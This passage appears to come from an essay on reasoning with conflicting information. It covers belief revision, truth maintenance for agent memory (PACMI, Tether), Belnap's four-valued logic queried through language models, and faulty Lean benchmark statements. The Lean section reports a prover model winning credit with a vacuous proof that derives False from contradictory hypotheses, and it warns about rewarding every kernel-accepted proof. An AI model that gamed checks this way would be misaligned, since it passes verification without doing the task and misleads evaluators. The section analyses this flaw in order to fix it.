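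Revision also gives priority to the newest information. If the reasoner has decided to accept not-X2 as new information, it stays, and the reasoner must choose what to give up from X0, R1 and R2. This is sensible when the world has changed or a better source has reported. The model that chose the library's second percentage over the first was applying this policy to a word problem, where it makes no sense because the premises don't call for revision.

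The theory also has practical limits. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM requires an ordering but provides little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. The operations are co-NP-complete in general, so exact versions are infeasible for large applications. Faster approximations exist, but they may lose the theoretical guarantees.

### PACMI: truth maintenance for an agent's memory

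Several groups revived these ideas in 2026 for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many sessions and keep written memories between them. A memory can become outdated and still look relevant. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address is wrong, and so are the restaurant suggestions and commuting plans based on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built what they describe as a truth maintenance system for memories written in natural language.

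PACMI stores the memories as a graph that records which memories support others and which ones each decision uses. When new evidence arrives, the program ranks up to six memories that the evidence might affect. A language model then classifies how the evidence relates to each memory, for example as an update, a contradiction, a refinement or unrelated, and fixed rules correct some of these classifications. If the evidence directly replaces a memory, the program marks that memory as superseded, then follows the dependencies outwards from it.

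In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent's memories about Hotel X support a claim that the agent has used in a decision. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on 10 January. PACMI marks the original memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical only. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the superseded one stays active, as Y1 did.

The program never deletes a memory. Instead, the four states raise or lower a memory's rank when the agent searches for something relevant to a question, and old records rank higher for questions about the past. Before answering, a language model also checks whether the question assumes an outdated fact. If so, PACMI adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

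The benchmark supplies the dependencies between the stored memories, so the language model does not infer them. The model only judges how new evidence relates to existing memories. The experiment therefore tests what an agent can do with a correct dependency graph.

That benchmark has 100 cases, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. The questions ask about the current state, take an outdated fact for granted, or ask about the past. Wang and colleagues compared PACMI with five other methods, using the same model to write all the answers:

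| Method | Treatment of old memories | Current state | Outdated premise | Past | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | retrieves by similarity of meaning | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Recency-RAG | also favours recent memories | 100% | 39% | 95% | 78% |
| LLM-Only Update | rewrites memories in place | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| CUPMem-style | marks directly replaced memories | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
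| A-MEM-style | retrieves linked notes together | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | marks replaced memories and their dependants | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions and the A-MEM-style method made 29, far too large a difference to be chance. The whole difference comes from the questions with an outdated premise. Rewriting memories in place scored 42 per cent, because it destroyed information that questions about the past needed. This also supports Doyle's practice of labelling beliefs "out" instead of deleting them.

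The result provides much less evidence about following dependencies. When Wang and colleagues switched off the cascade, so that only directly replaced memories changed state, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated premises had a far larger effect, raising errors on the questions with an outdated premise from 3 to 50 and lowering overall accuracy to 83 per cent, below the A-MEM-style method. None of the other methods had such a check, so it probably accounts for most of PACMI's lead. The check also requires an extra model call for nearly every question.

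The cascade had little chance to affect the answers on this benchmark. Each case has six memories and the agent can retrieve five entries, so the answering model had the new evidence 98.7 per cent of the time and could work out the consequences itself. PACMI marked every dependent memory correctly, but Wang and colleagues don't count this as an advantage over other methods, because the correct states follow mechanically from a graph that the program already had.

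The benchmark also has no conclusions with two independent supports. PACMI downgrades every memory that it reaches from a superseded one, and when several paths reach the same memory, it assigns the most severe state. In the variant with "if Y1 then X5", it would mark X5 as doubtful even though Y1 still supports it, whereas Doyle's system would keep X5. PACMI also doesn't weigh the new evidence against the old memory. It accepts the newer statement once the model classifies it as an update.

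### When failures are far from their effects

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also led by Yiqi Wang, studies a related system, Tether, in which following dependencies made a very large difference. The study simulated agents that publish software, datasets and similar objects after verifying them. In one history, a library passes verification because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory contains a true record that the library once passed, but nothing in that record, the request or the revocation notice connects the library to the key.

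When the agent reaches a verdict, Tether has a language model record what the verdict depends on. Whenever the agent consults its memory, a program checks everything that each passing verdict depends on, directly or indirectly. If any of it has failed or has a newer version, the program presents the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check that verdict's object again. Doing this for every newer version is cautious but sometimes unnecessary.

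With an ordinary memory that stored facts separately, the agent published 844 (62 per cent) of the 1,364 objects that had failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, it published 4 and made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

What the answering model could see largely explains the contrast with PACMI. When the agent with ordinary memories relied on an outdated verdict and could see no record about the failed ancestor, it published the object in 645 of 657 cases. When it could see such a record, it published less often, but still did so in 199 of 318 cases. Even when the models that wrote and read the memories could both see the entire store, the agent published 25 per cent of the objects with an upstream failure.

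Wang and colleagues also tried withdrawing every earlier passing verdict whenever anything failed, which is equivalent to refusing to affirm Y1 because X2 is in dispute. The method was as safe as Tether for upstream failures, but the agent rechecked nearly every unaffected object, compared with about 15 per cent under Tether.

### When the dependency records have gaps

Truth maintenance's guarantee holds only for recorded dependencies. If a model fails to record that X3 depends on X2, the system will withdraw X2 and leave X3, X4 and X5 in place. If the model wrongly records that Y1 depends on X2, the system will withdraw Y1 unnecessarily.

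Wang and colleagues measured both errors for Tether. When users stated the relations in the same session as the verdict, the model recorded 2,574 of the 2,578 true dependencies and only one false one. But the rate of missed dependencies rose sharply when the relations arrived in a different session:

| When the user stated the relations | Dependencies recorded | Objects with an upstream failure that the agent published |
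|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| One verification session earlier | 84% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions later | 66% | 22.1% |

None of the recorded dependencies in this test were false, and almost all the harm came from missing ones. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects whose recorded chain was missing a link, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. With two other memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, the rate stayed at 2 to 3 per cent regardless of timing, because the agent rechecked almost everything. Wang and colleagues accept that an agent that must never publish a failing object should still recheck almost everything when its records may be incomplete.

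When the relations came first, the model missed dependencies only when the relevant fact was out of view. It recorded all 274 dependencies for which the fact was visible and none of the other 52. When the relations came last, the model also had to go back and amend a stored verdict. Even with that verdict in view, it added only 162 of 236 such dependencies.

Missing links did more harm than false ones in tests by Wang and colleagues. When they deleted 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the recorded links at random, the agent published about 6, 11 and 21 per cent of the objects with an upstream failure. Adding 20 per cent more links, all false, left safety unchanged but doubled the checks on unaffected objects. False links did so little harm because the agent had a reliable check to repeat. If a reasoner cannot verify Y1 independently, a false link would make it lose Y1.

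Longer chains are also more likely to have gaps. If a model misses each link with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the chance that a chain of *d* links has at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*. With a 10 per cent miss rate, that chance is 41 per cent for the five steps from X0 to X5 and 88 per cent for 20 steps. With the 0.2 per cent miss rate that Tether achieved under the best conditions, it is about 4 per cent for 20 steps.

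Weaker models miss failures as well as dependencies. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the memories and acted on them, the agent published 30 per cent of the objects that had an upstream failure. In 210 of those 411 cases, the records lacked a dependency link, and in the other 201, the model had never recorded the failure. Better dependency records would not have helped in those 201 cases, just as they cannot help a problem solver that never notices the contradiction.

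*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy, but on a narrower kind of record. GPT-4o translated conversations into a map of claims and their supports, and a program then traced the effects of a withdrawn premise. On one benchmark, GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a relevant premise. On another, the map it built from numbered facts agreed almost perfectly with one built from the benchmark's structured data. Both tests mainly measure whether the model notices that one statement has replaced or removed another. An ordinary conversation was harder. In a scripted 13-turn discussion among engineers, models had to classify what each turn did to the claims under discussion. The best model classified 63 per cent of turns exactly right, and no model managed more than 50 per cent on the four turns that changed the status of a claim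 or the range of possibilities.

Tracing the consequences is the easy part once the dependencies are correct. In 64 scenarios where they were, He and colleagues found that following every link identified exactly the right steps in all 64, while following only direct links did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain.

Some systems rely on a dependency graph whose accuracy nobody has measured. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that rolls back conclusions when later evidence undermines them. The share of accepted conclusions that later evidence invalidated fell from 31.7 to 13.1 per cent. However, the system also blocks risky conclusions in advance, which is a likelier cause of the drop than the rollbacks, because a rollback happens only after evidence has undermined a conclusion. Abaskohi and colleagues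 acknowledge that their automatically built graph may lack dependencies, and they did not test its accuracy.

Dependencies would be harder to track in a chain of thought than in Tether's conversations, where users pasted in records stating which object used which. A model writing a solution seldom lists the earlier lines that each step relies on. If a program assumed that each line depends on the one before it, then after a silent bypass in the apple sum it would link the correct answer to the mistaken 12 and withdraw both. To avoid this, the program would have to infer dependencies that the text does not state, which Wang and colleagues did not test with Tether.

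## Reasoning with both sides of a conflict: the Belnap computer

Truth maintenance withdraws beliefs until a conflict is gone, so it needs dependency records and a way to choose what to withdraw. A program can avoid that choice by keeping both X2 and not-X2 and reasoning with a paraconsistent logic. The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed such a logic for this purpose in *How a Computer Should Think* (1977).

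Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several sources, some of them mistaken. The computer can't tell which sources to trust, so it records only what they have told it. Each statement gets one of four values:

- True: at least one source has asserted it and none has denied it.
- False: at least one source has denied it and none has asserted it.
- Both: at least one source has asserted it and at least one has denied it.
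- Neither: no source has asserted or denied it.

These values describe reports, not facts, so a user of the logic doesn't have to believe that X2 really is both true and false. Logicians call the formal system first-degree entailment, or FDE. According to *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026), Anderson and Belnap had already published it in 1963, and Dunn had studied a four-valued interpretation in 1966. Belnap's new idea was to read the values as information that a computer has received.

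### The tables for "not", "and" and "or"

The rules for combining values are the familiar ones, except that they treat truth and falsity separately. Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, remarks that a classical logician could call them long-winded but not mistaken:

- Not-A is told true if A is told false, and told false if A is told true.
- "A and B" is told true if both parts are, and told false if at least one part is.
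- "A or B" is told true if at least one part is, and told false if both parts are.

"Not" therefore swaps True and False and leaves Both and Neither unchanged. The other two tables are:

| and | True | False | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Both | Neither |
| False | False | False | False | False |
| Both | Both | False | Both | False |
| Neither | Neither | False | False | Neither |

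| or | True | False | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| False | True | False | Both | Neither |
| Both | True | Both | Both | True |
| Neither | True | Neither | True | Neither |

The odd entries combine Both with Neither. If X2 is Both and nobody has mentioned Z, then "X2 and Z" is False. A source has denied X2, which is enough to deny the conjunction, and asserting the conjunction would require support for Z, which nobody has supplied. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses the same table for "and" and calls this a pessimistic way to resolve two incompatible kinds of ambiguity.

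The computer accepts a statement if its value is True or Both. Premises entail a conclusion if, under every assignment of the four values where the computer accepts all the premises, it also accepts the conclusion.

### Why explosion fails, and what else fails with it

Suppose X2 is Both and Q, the claim that the moon is made of cheese, is False. Not-X2 is then Both. "X2 or Q" is also Both, because the computer has been told that X2 is true and also that X2 and Q are false. The computer accepts X2, not-X2 and "X2 or Q", but it doesn't accept Q. The three-line proof of explosion therefore fails at its last step, disjunctive syllogism.

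Rules written in the classical way need that step too, and FDE has no "if" of its own. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from a project that collects problems for automated theorem provers, lists "not", "and" and "or" as its only connectives. With "if Y0 then Y1" written as "not-Y0 or Y1", the two arguments have the same form:

| Explosion | Applying the rule about Y0 | Value | Accepted? |
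|---|---|---|---|
| Not-X2 | Y0 | Both | yes |
| X2 or Q | Not-Y0 or Y1 | Both | yes |
| Q | Y1 | False | no |

So Y1 no longer follows from Y0 and its rule, although nobody in the example has denied Y0, because entailment must hold under every assignment, including those where Y0 is Both. FDE prevents the conflict over X2 from spreading, but it also blocks Y1, a harmless conclusion that containing the conflict was meant to preserve.

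The computer can still infer the weaker claim "Y1, or Y0 is both true and false". If it could rule out a conflict about Y0, it could infer Y1.

### Two ways to recover Y1

One remedy is to add the stronger conditional found in relevant logics, which isn't defined through "not" and "or". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lets a reasoner infer B from A and "if A then B" even when the information is inconsistent. The reasoner can also infer not-A from not-B and "if A then B". In the example, the computer derives X1 to X5 from X0, and it derives not-X1 and not-X0 from not-X2. X0, X1 and X2 become Both, while X3, X4, X5 and Y1 are True.

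X5 depends on the conflict but has the same value as Y1. The four values don't record where a conclusion came from, so a user who sees only "X5: True" gets no warning of the conflict. De Kleer's labels would show the difference between X5 and Y1.

Diderik Batens and his colleagues in Ghent developed another remedy, adaptive logics, which treat each statement as consistent until something shows otherwise. The computer starts from "Y1, or Y0 is both true and false", finds no sign of a conflict about Y0 and concludes Y1. But it can't assume that any of X0, X1 and X2 is consistent, because the premises entail that at least one of them is Both, without showing which.

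| How the computer treats "if A then B" | X5 | Y1 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| As "not-A or B" | doesn't follow | doesn't follow | doesn't follow |
| As a relevant conditional | follows | follows | doesn't follow |
| As "not-A or B", assuming consistency by default | doesn't follow | follows | doesn't follow |

The adaptive approach comes closest to localising the conflict, but its conclusions are provisional. If the computer later derives a conflict about Y0, it has to withdraw Y1. The approach therefore still requires withdrawal, but of conclusions rather than premises.

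### A language model as the source

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the source of information for a Belnap computer. The logic program selects the claims it needs and queries the model about them one at a time. Each claim is atomic, meaning it contains no "not", "and", "or" or quantifier such as "all". Other systems typically use a model to translate text into formulas for a solver.

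For each claim, the program asks the model whether it can verify the claim and, in a separate prompt, whether it can refute it. It asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. The pair of verdicts gives the value:

| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | True | Penguins are birds |
| no | yes | False | Penguins fly |
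| yes | yes | Both | |
| no | no | Neither | The discovery of America happened in 1492 |

The model's reason for the last verdict was that people disagree about who discovered America.

The program stores each pair permanently, so the same claim has the same value throughout a derivation. It then reasons with a tableau prover, which breaks statements into simpler parts and searches for an assignment of values that satisfies them all.

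Allen and colleagues use AC, the logic of analytic containment introduced by Richard Angell, rather than Belnap's own logic, with a set of tableau rules called ACrQ. AC also allows for the program asking a question and getting no usable reply. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, traces this reading to Thomas Ferguson, one of Allen's co-authors, who studied what happens when a Belnap computer develops a fault. Each verdict can then be yes, no or undefined, which makes nine possible pairs. If a verdict on one part of a statement is undefined, the corresponding verdict on the whole statement is undefined too. As a result, X2 doesn't entail "X2 or Q", because the lookup for Q might fail, and the proof of explosion fails at its first step as well as its last.

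AC's general rules also avoid the problem with Y1. The program accepts "every benzodiazepine is nonaddictive" only if it accepts "nonaddictive" for every drug it accepts as a benzodiazepine, so it can apply the rule to Valium even when other information conflicts. This amounts to a stronger conditional, but it doesn't work backwards. If the model refutes "Valium is nonaddictive", the program does not infer that Valium isn't a benzodiazepine.

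### What the theorem guarantees

Allen and colleagues prove that using a language model in this way preserves the soundness and completeness of the prover. Soundness means that if the prover derives a conclusion from some premises, every set of model verdicts that makes the premises accepted also makes the conclusion accepted. Completeness means that the prover can derive every conclusion that is accepted under all such sets of verdicts.

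The proof is short. Once the program has stored the model's verdicts, they form a table that assigns a value to every atomic claim, which is all an ordinary interpretation of AC does. A program could also reproduce any ordinary interpretation by filling the table in advance. The two kinds of interpretation therefore make the same inferences valid. Ferguson had already proved ACrQ sound and complete for the ordinary kind, so it is sound and complete for both.

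The theorem assumes that the stored verdicts never change and that the wording of each question faithfully expresses the formula, but it doesn't assume that the verdicts are right. The proof would still work if the program tossed a coin for each verdict and stored the result. Allen and colleagues say in their extended version of 2026 that the results concern how the reasoner treats verdicts, not how good the verdicts are. Storing a verdict makes the model stable, but it also preserves any mistake until something prompts the program to ask again.

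The assumption about wording can also fail. The prototype gives the model the formula itself, such as "Nonaddictive(valium)". This works for familiar words, but a model can't assess "Addictive(compound7)". Allen and colleagues also warn that a formula such as "Monitored(warfarin)" may get the value Neither because its name doesn't elicit knowledge that the model has.

### How good the verdicts are

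Allen and colleagues tested the verdicts on 800 question-and-answer pairs, half of them with wrong answers. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged the pairs. For comparison, the same models also judged each pair with a single true-or-false question about the answer.

The two-question method counted as abstaining when it rated a claim Both or Neither. Coverage is the share of pairs on which it gave a definite verdict. Macro F1 averages a model's scores on true and false answers. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.5 on these balanced sets.

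| Benchmark and models | Two questions: F1 | Two questions: coverage | One question: F1 | One question: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.70 | 59% | 0.63 | 100% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.61 | 50% | 0.56 | 100% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.74 | 58% | 0.66 | 100% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.62 | 50% | 0.57 | 100% |

Asking both questions raised F1 by about 0.06 on average and left almost half of the pairs without a verdict. It also used about twice as many tokens and took 2.5 to 3 times as long.

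The F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because the one-question judge had to answer the hard cases that the two-question judge skipped. Allen and colleagues regard the trade-off as a strength, since a cautious system should abstain when it would otherwise guess. That's reasonable in medicine. But they didn't compare their method with a one-question judge that could also abstain, for example when its repeated answers disagreed. The experiment therefore shows that abstaining helps, but not that separate verification and refutation are a better way to decide when to abstain.

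The wording of the prompts also had a large effect. Averaging the published results over both benchmarks and all six models gives:

| Type of prompt | Both | Neither | Definite verdict | Two questions: F1 | One question: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 10% | 21% | 69% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 46% | 7% | 47% | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Instructions with worked examples | 36% | 7% | 57% | 0.65 | 0.59 |

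Allen and colleagues conclude that models contradict themselves more often than they lack knowledge, but the opposite is true with the short prompts. They also say that Both reflects a real inconsistency in the model's knowledge, which no rewording of the claim could resolve. But rewording the instructions clearly changes the results. The longer verification prompt tells the model that its goal is "not to find fault", while the longer refutation prompt tells it to build a case against the answer. A model that follows both instructions may well argue for each side in turn, as a debater would, so many of these conflicts probably come from the prompts.

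The same caution applies to the comparison of model families. On SimpleQA with step-by-step instructions, the two GPT models gave the value Both to 59 per cent of claims, and the two Claude models gave it to 20 per cent. With short questions, the figures were about 10 and 4 per cent.

The value Neither is also hard to interpret. Allen and colleagues say it lets a program distinguish a model that lacks relevant knowledge from one that has conflicting evidence. Yet the model could describe the disagreement about the discovery of America, and the claim still came out as Neither.

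### A test with false medical rules

The extended version adds a working prover, tested on drug safety. The knowledge base has 28 general rules and 200 facts about individual drugs. Some of the rules are deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are nonaddictive". The program applied the rules until nothing new followed, which produced 712 further claims. It prompted GPT-4o to try both to verify and to refute each one.

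It found 92 conflicts between the knowledge base and the model. In 25 of them, the rules implied that an opioid was nonaddictive. In 11, they implied that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma, and in 7, that a fluoroquinolone was safe for children. Correct conclusions, such as that ibuprofen relieves pain, caused no conflicts. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model, while applying the rules took 6 milliseconds.

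The test is a useful demonstration because an ordinary consistency check would have missed these errors. The claim that opioids are nonaddictive contradicts nothing else in the knowledge base, so the conflict appears only when the program consults another source. The test is weaker as evidence of reliability. Allen and colleagues call it deliberately artificial, and they don't report how many of the false conclusions GPT-4o failed to refute or how many true ones it wrongly refuted.

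They also emphasise that the knowledge base remained satisfiable despite the 92 conflicts. This logic guarantees that. If every atomic claim has the value Both, the program accepts every claim, every negation and every rule, so no list of assertions can be unsatisfiable. The knowledge base would have remained satisfiable even if GPT-4o had refuted all 712 claims.

The prototype also differs from the theorem's setting, where the model's pair of verdicts is the claim's value and "Valium is nonaddictive" would be False. In the prototype, the model's refutation is added to the knowledge base as one more report, so the claim becomes Both because the rules support it and the model refutes it. This is closer to Belnap's original picture of a computer with several sources, but most of the conflicts in this test are therefore between the rules and the model rather than within the model's own knowledge.

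### What it leaves undecided

The method's main attraction is that it can still use conflicting verdicts. In the factuality test, the larger models gave the value Both to about 30 per cent of claims. If a classical prover took both verdicts as premises and conflicts occurred independently, a derivation that used ten claims from the test would contain at least one contradiction about 97 per cent of the time. A Belnap computer can report which claims are in dispute and continue reasoning with the others.

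But the program stores the conflict without resolving it. A doctor who asks whether Valium is addictive learns that the rules and the model give conflicting answers, and still has to find out which is right. Allen and colleagues defend this by treating Both as a legitimate state of knowledge that doesn't need repair. That may suit a program that reviews a knowledge base for experts, but it is less helpful for one that has to act. Allen and colleagues leave combining the program with truth maintenance to future work.

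A conflict can also affect later conclusions that aren't marked as disputed, as with X5. Suppose another rule allowed pharmacies to sell nonaddictive drugs without a prescription. The program would apply this rule to Valium too, because the program accepts claims whose value is Both. The new conclusion would count as disputed only if the model refuted it separately. Allen and colleagues say that their reasoner can identify which conclusions depend on disputed premises, but they don't measure how well it does this.

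The program also detects a conflict only when the two verdicts concern the same claim. "Addictive" and "nonaddictive" are separate predicates, so a model could verify both for Valium without producing a Both, unless a rule connected them. Chains of thought have the same problem. In the apple sum, "the total is 12" and "the total is 8" are different atomic claims, so the program detects a conflict only if it has a rule that there is just one total.

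Lewis raised a more basic objection in 1982, based on his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these but never all three together, because he drew on different parts of his beliefs in different situations. He therefore argued that people limit the effects of inconsistent beliefs by keeping their beliefs in separate fragments and reasoning within one fragment at a time. On this view, Belnap's table for "and" is wrong about inconsistent information, because under it "X2 and not-X2" is accepted whenever X2 is Both, even if no source has asserted the two together.

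The objection applies well to language models. The verification and the refutation come from separate prompts, so a model that gives both verdicts may never have endorsed the contradiction in a single response. Lewis's alternative resembles reasoning from consistent fragments of the premises. Its drawback is that a reasoner who never mixes fragments can't reach Y1 if Y0 comes from one fragment and its rule from another.

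Allen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their logic is more useful than a classical prover that repairs its premises. They propose a comparison that would measure how often the classical prover breaks down or needs a repair, and how much conflict reports help people who maintain knowledge bases.

In other work from 2026, Basu changes the values themselves, splitting Neither into "not known yet" and "unknowable". If X2 is Both and Z is not known yet, "X2 and Z" is also not known yet, because Z may still turn out to be true. In Belnap's table, it would be False. This distinction could help a program decide whether to search for more evidence. However, Basu's logics also count "unknowable" as an accepted value, so a program using them would accept both an unknowable claim and its negation.

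*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) replaces the four values with three numbers, for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, which can all be high at once. A model can supply these numbers directly, and they can show whether a conflict is slight or serious. But they would have to be reliable, and language models' confidence scores are often badly calibrated, which is partly why Allen and colleagues base abstention on paired verdicts.

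## Proofs that succeed because the hypotheses conflict: Lean

A Belnap computer can accept X2 and not-X2 without deriving Q because its logic lacks the rule of explosion. Lean, a proof assistant that many researchers use to train and test models on mathematics, has that rule. A person or a language model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that the proof establishes the theorem.

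Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, follow a benchmark problem from ordinary language to a reported score. Someone translates the problem into a formal statement, a prover (usually a language model trained for the purpose) writes a proof, Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it, and a script adds the result to the model's score. The kernel checks only whether the proof proves the formal statement. It doesn't check whether the statement means the same as the original problem, or whether the theorem's hypotheses can all be true at once.

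When a theorem's hypotheses can't all be true together, a correct proof may be vacuous, meaning that it derives the conclusion from the contradiction alone. For example, a theorem might assume that an integer x is both less than and greater than 0, and conclude that x has some property P. Lean will accept a proof of this theorem whatever P is.

### A word with period zero

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a real case from an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite word *W* made of the letters a and b. *W* has minimal period *N*, meaning that it repeats every *N* letters and at no shorter interval, and *N* is greater than 2^*n* for some positive whole number *n*. A finite word *U* is "ubiquitous" if *U*a, *U*b, a*U* and b*U* all appear in *W*. The task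 is to prove that at least *n* ubiquitous words exist.

The Lean version has three hypotheses about N:

- N is greater than 2^*n*.
- W has period N.
- No natural number smaller than N is a period of W.

The last hypothesis was meant to express that N is minimal. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and every word has period 0, because moving zero places always leads to the same letter. So no word can satisfy all three hypotheses.

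A model produced a proof that uses this. In words, its steps are:

1. The aim is to derive False, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold.
2. N is greater than 0, because 2^*n* is at least 2 and N is greater than that.
3. Since 0 is smaller than N, the minimality hypothesis applies to it, so 0 is not a period of W.
4. But 0 is a period of W, because the letter at position *z* + 0 is the letter at position *z*.
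5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, which gives False.
6. Anything follows from False, so it is enough to prove False instead of the theorem's conclusion.
7. Step 5 has already done that.

None of the seven steps mentions ubiquitous words. The same steps would prove any other statement, including that W has no ubiquitous words.

As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, Lean correctly accepted the proof. The error was in the translation, which CombiBench has since corrected. The minimality condition should apply only to numbers between 0 and N, excluding 0.

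The proof also includes a comment that explains the conflict, so anyone who read it would have learned that the statement was faulty. DeepSeek-R1's answer about the yarn disclosed less. But a benchmark script records only whether the kernel accepted the proof.

### How common such faults are

To find out how many benchmark problems have faults, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that examine Lean statements automatically. They ran them on five widely used benchmarks in 13 versions. The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a proof or other certificate that a machine can check. (One passage gives 399, but the figures for the individual versions add up to 398.)

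The table combines the versions of each benchmark. The last column shows the certified issues that remain after subtracting the two kinds the audit counts separately.

| Benchmark | Versions | Problems | Findings | Certified | Added axioms | Counterexamples | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 | 0 | 56 | 91 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 | 199 | 5 | 4 |
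| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 | 0 | 11 | 25 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 199 | 79 | 120 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give no separate count of vacuous theorems. The remainder of 120 is a rough guide at best, because their table omits some smaller categories and they warn that one statement can trigger several checks.

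These totals also count many problems more than once. The smaller FormalMath version is drawn from the larger one. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test sets, and each contributes the same 74 findings.

Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean assigns a value to expressions that would otherwise be undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, for example, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A program can flag every division whose divisor might be zero, but the flag matters only if the divisor can actually be zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were real problems.

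Half of the certified issues are axioms, which are statements that a file includes without proof. A prover could cite one instead of proving the result. That spoils a test, but it doesn't make the hypotheses contradictory. In the example Ammanamanchi and colleagues give, the axiom is that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, which is true.

The number of vacuous theorems could also be higher than the remainder suggests. The audit checks for them by trying to refute the hypotheses with two of Lean's automatic proof methods, one for linear arithmetic and one for simplifying expressions. These methods work well on "x is less than 0 and greater than 0", but they could easily miss the CombiBench contradiction, which appears only when somebody thinks to apply the minimality condition to 0.

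### What corrections did to the scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified faults and gave both versions of each to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected statements, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Faults of this kind lower scores because they add impossible problems to the total.

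Other faults raise scores. For example, some statements in ProofNet were weaker than the original problems and so easier to prove. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested had lower pass rates on a human-corrected version, though the audit does not give the size of the drop. Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them can partly cancel out within one benchmark.

Neither comparison isolates vacuous theorems. The 20 statements can't have included any, since a vacuous theorem is always provable in principle. Vacuous theorems probably have little effect on most scores. In the full FormalMath set, at most 86 of the 5,560 problems fall into the remainder, so even if all 86 were vacuous and a prover exploited every one, its score would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. Vacuous theorems are a bigger problem when someone relies on a particular theorem, or when a developer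 rewards a prover for every proof that the kernel accepts.

### Trying to prove False

The most direct test for contradictory hypotheses is to keep them, replace the conclusion with False and look for a proof. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *DeepSeek-Prover* to clean up training data and called it hypothesis rejection. They had a model translate 869,659 mathematics problems from the internet into Lean. The same model then rated the quality of each statement and tried to derive False from its hypotheses. The two filters left 712,073 statements, but Xin and colleagues don't report how many each removed.

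One rejected theorem about an angle included the hypothesis that every complex number *z* satisfies *z*² = −1, *z*³ = −1 and *z*⁶ = 1. The model derived False in one line by setting *z* to 1, which gives 1 = −1.

Another theorem concerned the determinant of a three-by-three matrix whose top row is a, b, c. Its hypothesis was that the determinant equals the same number D for all non-zero values of a, b and c, and its conclusion was that D² = 154. No such D exists, because the determinant is 13 when a, b and c are all 1, and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1.

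The correction that Xin and colleagues propose removes the contradiction but doesn't produce a true theorem. The corrected statement defines D as the determinant for given non-zero values of a, b and c, but its conclusion is still that D² = 154. This is false when a, b and c all equal 1, because D² is then 169. A statement with consistent hypotheses can still be wrong, and Xin and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of their statements were wrong even after filtering.

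To avoid wasting time on false statements, Xin and colleagues also searched for proofs of the conclusion and its negation at the same time, both from the same hypotheses, and stopped when either search succeeded. They say that proving one conclusively shows that the other is unprovable, but that holds only if the hypotheses are consistent. If the hypotheses are contradictory, both are provable, and whichever proof the model finds first would go into the training data.

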